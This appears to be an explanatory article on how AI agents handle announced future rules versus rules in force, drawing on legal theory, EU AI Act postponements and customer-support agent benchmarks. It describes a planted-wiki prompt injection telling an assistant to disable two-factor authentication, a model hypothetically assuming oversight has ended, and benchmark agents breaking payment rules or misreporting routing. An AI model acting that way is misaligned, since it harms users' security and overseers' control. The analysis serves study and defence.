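# How AI Agents Distinguish Announced Future Rules from Rules in Force

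## When a rule is announced, in force and applicable

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, changing records or issuing refunds. It receives its rules as text from several sources. The company that runs the agent writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts. Users add their own instructions, and the agent retrieves documents as it works, such as policy pages, contracts and statutes. Any of these may contain a rule that already binds, a rule that will bind from a later date, or a rule that will bind only if a stated event occurs. The model receives all of them in the same form, so it can only tell from the wording whether a rule binds today or starts next January.

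An agent that handles refunds can issue one under a rule that has not yet taken effect, or keep issuing them under a rule that has ended. Few researchers have directly tested agents on future-dated rules, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as choosing the right version of a statute. The vocabulary comes largely from law, where people have long had to decide which rule covers which case.

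### From draft to repeal

A rule usually starts as a draft, which binds nobody. Someone with authority then adopts it and, on its announcement date, makes it known. From its effective date it is in force, which means it is part of the current body of rules. The two dates can coincide, but lawmakers often leave a gap between them, which lawyers call *vacatio legis*. *Validity versus Applicability* (Carpentier, 2018) gives French examples of very different lengths. By default, a French statute applies from the day after its publication. A new Penal Code passed in 1992 applied only from 1 March 1994, and a constitutional amendment on referendums, promulgated in July 2008, did not apply until January 2015. One common reason for delay is that the government may have to write detailed decrees before anyone can apply the statute.

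Before a rule takes effect, the issuer can still amend, postpone or withdraw it. Once in effect, the rule lasts until it expires or the issuer repeals or replaces it. The text of a replaced, or superseded, rule may remain for years in the documents that an agent searches. Lawmakers often add a transitional provision, a clause on how to treat cases that span the change. In *LexKairos* (2026), Li, Feng and colleagues test language models on the timing of Chinese law. They warn that a court may decide on the wrong legal basis if it applies a statute too early or after its replacement.

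### In force and applicable

Legal theorists separate two questions: whether a rule is in force, and whether it is applicable to a given case, so that whoever decides the case must use it. Carpentier uses the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's account of why the answers can differ. Whether a rule applies depends on other rules, called "norms of applicability", that govern how officials use it. These include general norms, such as the ban on punishing acts that were legal at the time, and particular ones, such as a clause in which a statute sets its own start date.

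The period when a rule is part of the law can differ from the period when courts apply it. France's new Penal Code became law in 1992, but courts could not apply it until March 1994. Courts also often continue to apply a repealed rule to cases that arose under it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) bases its test of Korean, US and German rules on this distinction.

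"Applicable" also has two senses. In *Applicability and Effectiveness of Legal Norms*, Navarro and Moreso (1997) call a norm internally applicable to the actions inside its "sphere of validity", roughly the people, places, times and matters it covers. A norm is externally applicable to a case when a judge has a legal duty to apply it there. In *Applicability of Legal Norms*, Navarro, Orunesu and colleagues (2004) argue that validity together with internal applicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this duty. For instance, judges sometimes have to apply foreign law, which is not part of their own legal system.

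Carpentier objects to the idea of a sphere of validity because it mixes two kinds of time. If a rule concerns murders committed at night, "at night" describes the crime. The date from which judges must apply the rule is an instruction to the judges and not part of that description. I think this is the most useful point in the debate for anyone who builds agents, because a start date kept separate from the content of a duty can change without changing the duty.

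He also asks in what sense a pending rule is a rule at all. A ban on public vaping that starts next year obliges nobody to stop today. He answers that the pending ban still affects officials. A legislature can repeal it before it starts, and in France the government has to write any necessary decrees within a reasonable time.

Official wording does not reliably distinguish between a rule being in force and being applicable. Carpentier writes that a norm "enters into force" on the day it becomes applicable, whereas EU law separates entry into force from application. Even the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists 1 August 2024 as the date of "Entry into force" and 2 August 2026 as the date when most of the rules "come into force". An agent that searches for the phrase will find both dates, but it needs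 the date from which the particular duty applies.

All of this theory concerns judges and officials, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy holds for choosing which rule to apply, because a refund agent, like a judge, has to match a case to a rule.

### A definition

A rule has content, an announcement date $a$, a start $s$ and an end $e$, which is infinitely late if nobody has set one. It may have a condition. It also has a reference event, the event whose date decides which version governs a case: a booking, a flight, a claim. Write $t(x)$ for the date of the reference event in case $x$. The rule governs $x$ when its issuer has authority over the case, its condition (if any) has occurred, and

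$$s \le t(x) < e.$$

The period includes its start date $s$ but not its end date $e$, so when a new version starts on the day the old one ends, each event falls under exactly one version. For a large statute, $s$ is the date the particular duty starts, which EU law calls its date of application. A transitional provision sets a different $s$ or $e$ for some class of cases.

The first thing to check is whether the person announcing a rule has the authority to make it, because a start date doesn't give them that authority. If a customer tells a refund agent that the refund limit doubles from Monday, the message doesn't create a rule, on Monday or later, because customers can't set the limit.

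Neither the announcement date nor today's date appears in the inequality. Today's date matters directly only when the reference event is the agent's own act. For example, if an agent is told to use a new email signature from 1 March, the signature depends on the date the agent sends the email. In most customer-service and legal cases, the reference event is something else and may happen weeks before or after the conversation.

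Premature compliance is applying a rule to a case before the rule governs it. This happens when the reference event falls before $s$ or the condition has not occurred. Late compliance is failing to apply a rule, or continuing to apply the old one, after the new rule governs the case. Both errors depend on when the rule governs the particular case, so an agent can commit premature compliance after the effective date and late compliance before it.

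### An invented airline policy

Suppose that on 10 November 2026 an airline announces that it will raise delay compensation from $100 to $150 for flights departing on or after 1 January 2027. The reference event is the departure. An agent then handles three cases, each with a delay long enough to qualify.

| Case | Correct amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December flight, claimed on 3 January | $100 | Paying $150 is premature compliance |
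| 5 January flight, claimed on 6 January | $150 | Paying $100 is late compliance |
| Question on 20 December about a 5 January flight | $150 if the flight is delayed | Quoting $100 is late compliance |

The $100 rule governs the claim for the 28 December flight, even though on 3 January that rule has ended and the $150 rule is in force. An agent that goes by the current date could get this wrong. When the customer asks on 20 December, the $100 rule is in force but will never cover the flight they are asking about. The agent should quote $150 as the amount under the announced policy. It should not pay anything yet, or tell the customer that compensation "is now $150", since compensation for a flight on 22 December would still be $100.

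Agents that use simple shortcuts get some of these right by luck. An agent that always uses the newest announced figure answers $150 every time and fails only on the December flight. An agent that uses the rule in force on the day of the conversation fails on both that flight and the advance question. Both agents would get full marks on a test made up only of January flights claimed in January.

Slightly different wording in the announcement would change the answers. If the new amount applied to claims made from 1 January, the December passenger who claimed on 3 January would receive $150. If it applied to bookings made from 1 January, a customer who already held a ticket on 20 December would receive $100 for the January flight.

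### When the start date moves

Unlike the invented airline, the EU did not keep to its dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover systems that the Act treats as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already under EU safety law (Annex I), as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists.

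The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. The European Commission lists the same dates on its official timeline. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. The legislators' reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

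An agent that relied on a 2025 guide could thus have read it correctly and still told a company in September 2026 that the Annex III duties already bound it. That is premature compliance caused by an outdated start date. Earlier, an agent could have made the opposite mistake of treating the proposed delay as law. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, but the legal date remained 2 August 2026 until the amendment entered into force. An agent asked in April 2026 should have given that date and could have added that a postponement was under discussion. To reconstruct the right answer for a past date, a system has to store both when a rule applies and when that information became available.

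The proposal also differed from the law that followed. As the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes it, the draft made the start conditional. The Annex III duties would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. If $d$ is the date of that confirmation, the start would have been

$$s = \min(d + 6\text{ months},\ 2\text{ December }2027).$$

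For Annex I, the wait was twelve months and the latest start date was 2 August 2028. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a "moving target" for businesses, because an early confirmation would have brought the start forward. The adopted text dropped the confirmation condition and fixed the start dates at the latest dates. CMS had called the earlier version "final", which an agent could easily take to mean adopted law.

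Official summaries can also contain wrong dates. The European Parliament briefing dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the Regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The difference does not affect when any duty starts, but it is a reason for an agent to take dates from the legal text where it can.

Under the amendment's transitional provisions, whether a rule applies can depend on other events as well as its start date. Providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. A provider whose system was on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while a provider who launched one on 10 August had no grace period. For high-risk systems, the deciding event is the first lawful sale or use in the EU of any unit of the same type and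 model. A unit sold in 2029 can therefore be exempt from the Annex III duties if the first unit went on sale in November 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since the duties began to apply. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

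## What an agent should do before a rule takes effect

Between a rule's announcement and its start, an agent should decide each case under the rule that governs it, tell people about the coming change if it affects them, and prepare for the start. Usually the old rule governs, except for questions about events after the start date. This default is based on analogy with how lawmakers, treaty negotiators and accountants handle waiting periods, not on experiments with agents.

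An agent should tell people about announced changes because a statement that is true today can still mislead someone who is planning ahead. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record its announcement on 28 May 2026 that it would remove two older models from ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 on 27 June and o3 on 26 August. If a company asked an agent in June which ChatGPT model to use for a project lasting until September, the agent would be wrong to call o3 retired. But if it recommended o3 without mentioning the August date, the company would lose its model in the middle of the project. Developers who use OpenAI's models through their own software don't need this warning, because the removal applied only to ChatGPT.

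The UK's official legislation website makes a similar distinction between current law and coming changes. Above the text of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, a statute on how to read other statutes, a note gives the date up to which editors have checked for changes in force and states that other changes may come into force later.

### Discounts, stricter practices, deadlines and bans

How much an agent can do early depends on the kind of rule. For example, a shop might announce a 20% discount on orders placed from 1 December. If a customer wants to order a $200 coat on 28 November, the agent has to charge $200, because the shop hasn't agreed to give up $40 on November orders. A manager with authority over prices could start the discount early, but the agent can't. It should mention the sale, which is public, and let the customer decide whether to wait.

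If the shop has told only its agent about the sale, the agent should keep it confidential but not deny it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to withhold information but says it should "basically never" lie or actively deceive. If a customer asks about upcoming sales, the agent can reply that it doesn't discuss future promotions.

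An agent has more freedom to act early when the coming rule is a stricter privacy practice. Suppose a company will stop asking callers for their date of birth from 1 March. An agent can drop the question in February if the current rule only allows it, since this obeys both rules. But if the current rule requires the question as an identity check, dropping it breaks that rule and may let a fraudster into someone's account. The agent should therefore look for an action that satisfies both rules and check that nobody loses anything by it.

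Accounting standard-setters state whether companies may adopt a new standard before it becomes mandatory. IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, became mandatory for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2019. A company could adopt it sooner if it also applied IFRS 15, the standard on revenue, and disclosed the early adoption. Standards with nearly the same content can differ on whether they allow this. In 2014 the international and US accounting boards published a jointly developed revenue standard. The international board allowed early adoption, but the US board forbade it for public companies. A year later the US board postponed the mandatory date and let companies adopt the standard on the original date.

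Under another international standard, IAS 8, companies that wait to apply a published standard must disclose that they haven't yet applied it and give whatever they can reasonably estimate about its likely effect. An agent should do much the same for a customer by using today's rule and explaining what will change.

Some rules require work before they start. Suppose that from 1 January a company will pay only suppliers whose tax numbers it has verified, and that verification takes three weeks. The agent has to start collecting and verifying the numbers by 11 December. If it waits until January, it won't be able to pay any suppliers until verification is finished. During December, it should still pay unverified suppliers whose invoices fall due.

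Section 13 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* lets officials prepare for, but not yet apply, an Act that Parliament has passed but that is not yet in force. If the Act gives them power to make regulations or appointments, give notices or prescribe forms, they may use that power early "so far as may be necessary or expedient" to bring the Act into force or give it full effect once it starts. For instance, if an Act set up a licensing body from April, a minister could appoint its members and issue application forms in January. Section 13 would not let the body fine an unlicensed business in January, because the fine would not help prepare for April.

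The power in section 13 begins only when Parliament passes the Act, so a bill isn't enough, and Parliament can exclude the power by showing a contrary intention. An agent can similarly start preparing once someone with authority has adopted the rule, unless that person wants it to wait. But section 13 grants legal power to prepare, and an agent has no equivalent, so its current instructions must permit every email it sends or record it collects while preparing.

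Bans raise the opposite problem, because people may rush to do what the rule will soon forbid. For example, a company announces that from 1 February nobody may permanently delete audit logs. On 30 January, a manager asks the agent to delete ten years of them. No rule in force forbids this, but if the agent complies, few logs will be left for the ban to protect.

International law covers this situation in Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Kritsiotis quotes in full in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of that treaty until it makes clear that it won't join. A state that has consented to a treaty has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

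A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect is much smaller than the duty to comply with it, but lawyers have trouble saying how much smaller. Under a treaty that bans landmines, for example, if every mine laid before the start date defeats the treaty's purpose, the ban in effect binds from signature and the start date is meaningless. If none of those mines defeats its purpose, a signatory may keep laying them until the ban takes effect.

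A workable middle course is for the agent to ask whether an act would destroy what the rule is meant to protect. Deleting ten years of logs two days before the ban would, so the agent should hold off and ask whoever issued the ban. Deleting one expired log on the usual schedule wouldn't. The agent shouldn't treat all early action as suspect, though. Shoppers buy before a tax rise, and lawmakers sometimes exempt early movers, as the EU did for types of high-risk AI system already on sale before its duties begin. Article 18 also binds only states that have signed or consented, so it is a better precedent for requests from the company that adopted the rule than for requests from a customer who never agreed to it.

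### Whether to apply stricter rules early

There is a reasonable case for going further and applying protective rules as soon as someone announces them. A company that will stop sharing customers' locations in March has presumably decided that the sharing harms customers, and it harms them just as much in January. An agent that switches early also can't miss the deadline.

One reason not to apply a stricter rule early is that the principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for, chose the date as well as the rule, for reasons the agent may not know. A delivery firm, for example, may depend on location data until March and need the time to replace it. An agent that enforced the AI Act's high-risk duties early would have asked companies to meet unfinished technical standards. Which rule counts as stricter also depends on whose interests are considered. A tighter fraud check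 protects the shop but locks out some honest customers.

AI developers' guidance supports the reply. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect the right of operators, the businesses that build on the model, to "make reasonable product decisions without requiring justification". A start date is normally such a decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, allows the assistant to use the purpose behind an instruction to interpret it, but not to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. OpenAI applies this limit even to its own mission of benefiting humanity, which it doesn't want models to pursue autonomously.

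Whether an agent should follow a rule early depends largely on whether the principal delayed it deliberately or just picked a convenient date, such as the first of the month. Agents usually can't tell, but they can offer to start early and let the principal decide. If the current conduct is seriously harmful, an agent may have grounds to refuse it now, but those grounds come from the harm and would exist even if no new rule had been announced.

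### When the start is uncertain

Sometimes an agent can't establish whether the new rule governs a case. Two policy pages give different start dates, or the record doesn't show when the customer booked. Let $p$ be the probability that the new rule governs, given what the agent has found. Let $E$ be the cost of applying it too early, when the old rule still governs, and $L$ the cost of applying the old rule too late. A correct decision costs nothing extra. The expected costs are then

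$$C_{\text{new}} = (1-p)E, \qquad C_{\text{old}} = pL.$$

Applying the new rule is cheaper when $(1-p)E < pL$. Adding $pE$ to both sides gives $E < p(E+L)$, so the agent should apply the new rule when

$$p > \frac{E}{E+L}.$$

This is the standard result for choosing between two errors when one is more harmful than the other. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. These invented cases show how far the threshold can move.

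| Possible new rule | $E$ | $L$ | Threshold | $p$ | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel allowance rises from $100 to $150 | $50 | $20 | 71% | 60% | Old rule |
| No customer files may go to a partner firm | $200 | $9,800 | 2% | 5% | New rule |
| Staff must delete records after two years | $20,000 | $1,000 | 95% | 90% | Old rule |

In the hotel allowance example, the company can't recover a $50 overpayment, while correcting an underpayment takes $20 of staff time. Paying $150 has an expected cost of $20, and paying $100 has an expected cost of $12. The agent should therefore pay $100 and top it up if necessary, even though the new rule probably applies.

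The file ban and the deletion duty are both stricter privacy rules, but their thresholds lie near opposite ends of the scale because the company can make up for the delay from holding back a file, while nobody can restore a deleted record. An agent that always chose the stricter rule when in doubt would therefore handle the files well but the records badly.

The formula accounts for doubt about whether a rule is in force, not for whether the rule is better. When the agent knows that the new rule isn't yet in force, $p$ is zero, and the formula favours the old rule however large $L$ is. The agent also needs to get its estimates of harm from its principal, because a customer who wants the new discount has a motive to exaggerate the damage from waiting.

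Asking is better than guessing when a reliable answer costs less than the cheaper guess. If a question costs $c$, the agent should ask when

$$c < \min\big((1-p)E,\; pL\big).$$

A question about the files is worth up to $190. A question about a single hotel claim is worth only $12 and would take $15 of a manager's time, so the agent shouldn't ask it. But if forty employees have claims that depend on the same uncertain date, the agent would expect to lose $480 by guessing, and one question would settle all the claims. Agents often handle many similar cases, which makes asking more worthwhile than it looks from any single case.

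Waiting can also help, for example when the company will publish the official notice tomorrow. It is safest when the reference event, whose date determines which version of the rule applies, has already happened. If that event is a hotel stay on 28 February, the same version applies whenever the agent pays the claim. If the reference event is the agent's own action, waiting can change which version applies, so a file transfer allowed on 28 February may be forbidden on 1 March. The agent should tell the user about this risk before it waits.

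OpenAI gives compatible advice without the arithmetic. It says that when a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, and that if an instruction may be mistaken, the agent should lean towards asking before taking actions with serious consequences. Askell and Carlsmith, however, warn against checking in more than necessary on simple tasks.

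### Drafts, rumours and users' claims

The chance that a company will adopt a rule is different from the chance that the rule governs a case today. If managers are 90% likely to approve a draft allowance of $150 for trips from next month, the chance that it governs a trip last week is still zero. An agent budgeting for a later trip can use the 90% estimate and show $150 as provisional. If a draft would apply to past events once adopted, the agent should still pay under the present rule, but it can mention that a further payment may follow.

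Preparation for a draft rule should take little effort and be easy to undo, because the final text may differ, as it did with the AI Act amendment. A rumour justifies even less preparation. An agent that reads a forum post about a new returns policy has reason to check the shop's policy page, but it should keep following the current policy if it finds nothing there.

A user's claim that a policy is changing is also a reason to check. OpenAI ranks instructions from developers (the businesses that build on its models) above those from users. It gives quoted text and tool results, such as web pages, no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them.

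Even a source that a user is entitled to rely on can be wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant that the IT department has updated its procedures and asks it to follow a page on the company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include, among ordinary security updates, instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. OpenAI wants the assistant to point these out and ask for confirmation before it changes anything. The instructions would be no safer if they took effect on Monday, and an agent that saved them until then without questioning them might carry them out as settled policy.

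Some requests don't depend on whether the announced rule is real. A user may write, "Your new privacy policy starts in March, so don't save my address." If users can already decline to have their address saved, the agent can comply without finding out whether the policy exists.

### Developers' published rules for models

The *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution both deal with change over time, though mostly with changes to the documents themselves. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions in a chain of command. An instruction doesn't apply if it conflicts with a higher one, if it appears to be a mistake, or if a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. "Later" refers to the order of messages, and none of these tests involves a start date.

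A developer might first tell an agent to offer 30-day returns, then write on 5 December that returns will be 14 days from 1 January. An agent that looked only at message order would switch to 14 days at once. OpenAI also requires the assistant to follow the intent of instructions, but the agent has to work out for itself that this means offering 30 days until 1 January, since the two messages don't conflict in December.

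The case is harder if the developer writes again on 10 December to allow 45 days "for the holidays". On 2 January, the 45-day instruction is more recent, but the 14-day rule has the later start date. The developer may have meant the extension to cover gifts bought in December, in which case the limit depends on the purchase date. The agent should ask the developer which limit applies.

OpenAI is more explicit about when permission ends. It wants the user and the assistant to agree on what an agent may do, and suggests recording this in a form with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Each agreement must include a timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new agreement. The suggested form has no field for an earliest time, although a developer could put one in the space for additional details.

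OpenAI tells a model to follow the version of the *Model Spec* it was trained on, "ignoring any previous, later, or alternative versions". A new version therefore reaches a model through training, whatever its publication date. According to the release notes, OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026. A model trained on the October 2025 text shouldn't adopt the August 2026 text if it finds it online, and a user can't change the model's behaviour by pasting in an invented version. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which may help with mistaken claims about policy, but OpenAI did not list the timing of instructions among the changes.

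In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's top priority to be not undermining human oversight of AI "during the current phase of development", a period with no end date. They want this because training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. They also expect the constitution to change in important ways.

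A model could misuse these statements by predicting that a later constitution will give it more freedom, deciding that the current phase is over, and acting as if it already had that freedom. It would then be following a rule that nobody has written. The constitution hardly permits this, since it asks Claude to respect oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It is safer to assume that the current phase lasts until Anthropic changes the rule.

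Under the constitution's guidance on helpfulness, Claude should look for the most plausible reading of an ordinary request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when the request is truly ambiguous. That guidance has no separate rule for an instruction that starts next month, so Claude has to treat the date as part of what the person wants.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is about keeping people in control of AI. Microsoft intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its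 AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation and had not yet used it in training.

An MAI model that finds the draft code in a web search in December 2026 should describe it as a draft. If a user insists that the code already requires the model to do something, the model should treat that like any other unsupported claim about policy. Duties that also appear in the model's present instructions, such as stopping when an authorised person says so, already apply.

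If Microsoft introduces the final code through training, the rules each model follows will depend on its training, not on the date someone uses it. A model from 2026 still in service in 2027 would keep following its earlier rules unless Microsoft retrained it or added the code to its instructions. Two Microsoft models could then both be correct in following different rules on the same day.

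## Finding the current rule in company policies that change

An agent can wait for a rule's start date only if it has found the rule and worked out that the rule hasn't taken effect. In a company, the facts it needs are usually spread across handbooks, announcements, old drafts and chat messages.

On 20 December 2026, a page in the invented airline's handbook still lists the compensation as $100. The November announcement sets it at $150 for departures from 1 January, and a September draft proposes $200. In a chat from the previous week, a supervisor wrote "it's $150 now".

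The agent first has to retrieve all four. Many agents use a search index, which cuts documents into short passages and returns the ones that best match a query. The index may return the passage with the $150 figure without the heading that gives its start date. It may not return the passage at all if the writer of the announcement called the payment a "disruption credit".

A November announcement that "compensation will rise" on 1 January describes a future change when it is written, but the current rule from that date on. A document can also show when it was written, when it was last edited and when the rule takes effect. An agent that mistakes the date of writing for the effective date will treat the rule as having begun in November.

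The agent also has to look for marks such as "draft" or "archived". The September page may be marked in its title, only in a folder name that the agent never sees, or not at all. Even a correctly marked page can be misread, because the $100 page will still apply to December flights after someone archives it in January.

Finally, the agent should reconcile the remaining texts by storing two entries, $100 for departures before 1 January and $150 for departures from then on, each with its source. If it trusted the newest text instead, it would follow the supervisor's chat message and pay $150 for a December flight. The draft and the chat message should change neither entry, because nobody with authority adopted the draft and the supervisor was only summarising the announcement.

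### A test with six stages of policy

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests these steps together by having one AI model build a customer support agent and then keep it up to date. The builder model reads a company's documents and team chats and writes an agent with its own instructions, notes and tools. When serving customers, the agent can no longer open the company's documents, so it can use only what the builder stored. The company's policies then change five times, and the builder updates the same agent each time, making six stages including the first build.

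The benchmark has 668 support tickets. The simulated customers who raise them show 14 kinds of behaviour, such as giving one detail at a time or correcting an earlier mistake. After each conversation, a program checks the state of the ticketing system, and a ticket passes only if every check succeeds. The researchers graded 15,571 conversations and compared seven builder models. Every support agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in the scores come from what the builders made.

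Dated rules appear in the part of the benchmark set at Skyway Air, a fictional airline. Its archive grows from 10,398 documents and chats to 10,684, and only a small fraction of them contain customer-support rules. At each update, a simulated clock moves forward and three to nine rules change. Some of the new rules start on a calendar date. The researchers planted decoys among the real policies, including dated drafts, expired rates and casual messages with old amounts. They archived retired pages without listing the changes and forbade builders to compare the documents with earlier copies.

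Many tickets come in pairs that open with the same message but have different facts and different correct outcomes, so an agent that gives both the same answer fails at least one. Other pairs fall on either side of a limit, such as delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Both designs would also work for testing whether agents follow a new rule too early or too late. Before the release, human reviewers confirmed that each ticket had a single correct outcome, and a scripted agent that followed the rules solved every ticket.

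The benchmark has two smaller parts. One is set at Redwood Inference, a fictional AI company that starts with 26 documents and ends with 79. The other reuses 67 Redwood tickets with five versions of the company's documents: complete, fragmented, incomplete, conflicting, and padded with irrelevant pages.

### Changed rules in notes and in raw documents

At Skyway, the researchers assigned each builder six designs in turn. In two of them, the support agent searched the raw documents, using either an index or read-only shell commands (typed instructions for listing, searching and opening files). In the other four, the builder first rewrote the policies. Two of these designs used linked notes, searched by index in one and by shell commands in the other. Another used a graph of connected facts, and the last used prompts and step-by-step workflows that needed no search. Each call to the model was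 limited to about 48,000 characters, so an agent could never read the whole archive at once.

Devanathan and colleagues sorted the tickets in the update stages by what had happened to the rules behind them. These are the pass rates for all six Skyway builders together.

| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Notes, shell commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
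| Prompts and workflows | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Raw documents, shell commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Notes, index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Raw documents, index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

With raw documents and an index, agents passed 47% of tickets on new rules but 34% on changed ones. The gap was 11 points with raw documents and shell commands, and 3 to 7 points in designs where a builder rewrites the documents as notes. The tickets on new and changed rules are different, so some of each gap may come from harder tickets. But every design was tested on the same tickets, so the raw documents probably caused the larger gaps. They keep superseded playbooks next to the updated ones, whereas a builder replaces the old value when rewriting the notes.

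Agents with shell commands scored 9 to 10 points higher than agents that used an index on the same material. With shell commands, an agent can list a page's headings and check for "draft" or "archived" before it reads a section, while an index returns passages without that context. When agents searched raw documents through an index, nearly half of their failed checks involved a rule they hadn't retrieved.

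Replacing old values works well when only the current rule matters, but it can cause errors when different rules apply to different dates. Under their guide to writing notes, builders should decide which of two conflicting values is current, and remove notes that no longer apply or mark them as replaced. If a builder for the invented airline kept only the $150, the agent would overpay for December flights, whether the builder made the change in December or in January. A safe note keeps both amounts with their departure dates.

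Builders also made mistakes while updating. At Redwood's first update, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date and missed the newly added files, and its agent's score dropped sharply. At Skyway, the first build largely determined how well an agent did later. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote clean, current notes at the start and led at every stage. GPT-6.1 Sol kept almost every needed rule but also kept outdated drafts, and it finished in the middle.

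Even the best design failed more than 40% of the tickets, often when the agent had the right rule in its files. In one ticket, the rule was that Skyway pays compensation for a cancellation only if it gave less than 72 hours' notice. The customer had five days' notice and asked the agent to skip the usual steps. Agents paid anyway in 27 of 36 attempts, including 23 of the 31 in which they had the rule. One agent that refused had used a calculation tool to work out that the customer had 119 hours' notice.

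The agents' pass rate was 66% with plain, cooperative customers, but less than half that with customers who gave a wrong detail and then corrected it, because agents often acted before the correction came. If the wrong detail were a travel date, an agent could apply the wrong version of a rule even though it had correctly worked out when each version applied.

### A ticket with two dated changes

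Devanathan and colleagues don't report a separate pass rate for tickets about effective dates. Their changed-rule category combines rules that start on a stated date with rules that simply changed between stages, and their appendix for the full results still only describes the planned tables. They have released the conversations, so other researchers could calculate the rate.

One ticket involving dated policy changes runs through all six stages. A passenger's vegetarian meal wasn't on board, and the flight landed more than four hours late. Skyway owes a goodwill credit for the meal and compensation for the delay. Compensation rises from $150 to $175 for requests handled from 15 August, and the goodwill credit rises from $50 to $60 on 1 November. For compensation, the reference event is the handling of the request, so an agent can use the rule in force that day.

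The August change didn't make the ticket harder. Just before it, 9 of the 24 agents with rewritten policies passed, as did 4 of the 12 with raw documents. Just after it, 10 of the 24 and 5 of the 12 passed. In 288 attempts after the $175 rule had arrived, no agent paid the old $150 on this ticket or on the only other Skyway ticket that ran through every stage. This is direct evidence that agents can avoid late compliance, though it comes from only two tickets.

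In the published account, the $175 amount first appears when it is already due, so the account isn't evidence that agents can avoid premature compliance. To test this, the researchers would have to give an agent the August announcement in July and see whether the agent still pays $150.

One agent, which Opus 5.5 had built with raw documents and an index, failed because of a misleading date. It searched for the 15 August update by name but paid $200 after finding a decoy page called "Disruption Compensation - Phase 2", which gave that amount with the date 12 August. Opus 5.5's agent with indexed notes passed this ticket at all six stages. Across all builders and stages, agents with notes and shell commands passed it 21 times out of 36, compared with 7 out of 36 for agents with raw documents and an index.

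### Stale versions and missing rules

A few old versions seem to do little harm. On one Skyway ticket about a hotel refund, agents that had three or four old versions passed all 14 attempts. But among tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to about one in three once the agent had six or more old versions.

The stale versions may not have caused all of that fall. Rules that change often may also be harder to apply, and the researchers recorded which versions an agent held but not which one it used. Still, the pattern suggests that companies should remove old versions, or store them with end dates, before they pile up.

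In the small Redwood archive, adding old and draft pages that contradicted the current rules didn't lower accuracy. Most builders read every file and discarded the outdated ones. The old and draft pages carried visible dates or marks, which real companies often leave off.

Deleting decisive clauses from two rules did far more damage, lowering the median builder's score by 15 points. One deleted clause named the team that handles audit log exports. The procedure instead listed the owners as "pending platform ownership update". The company had in effect announced a future rule without saying what it would be, so the agent should have left the team field unchanged or passed the ticket to a person.

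Agents did so in only 8 of 70 attempts. In 57 they sent the request to a team called Eng Platform, and in 17 of those conversations they told the customer that the platform team had the request. Devanathan and colleagues trace the name to a retired note marked as no longer applicable. But their appendix shows builders taking it from a list of urgent-incident contacts, so it isn't clear how many relied on the retired note.

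All seven builders gave their agents a routing rule that no current document contained. The agents that passed hadn't noticed the gap either; they had only put off choosing a team until they had collected more details. A builder could prevent this error by recording the rule's status as "no owner until the company announces one", because leaving the status blank makes a guess more likely.

### Superseded decisions without a label

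*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) also has AI models build customer-service agents from a company's records, but it makes superseded rules harder to recognise. The records include emails, support transcripts, spreadsheets and recordings. The benchmark bans phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance" from the emails. Instead, a later thread reaches a different decision, and the model has to work out from dates and content which decision is in force.

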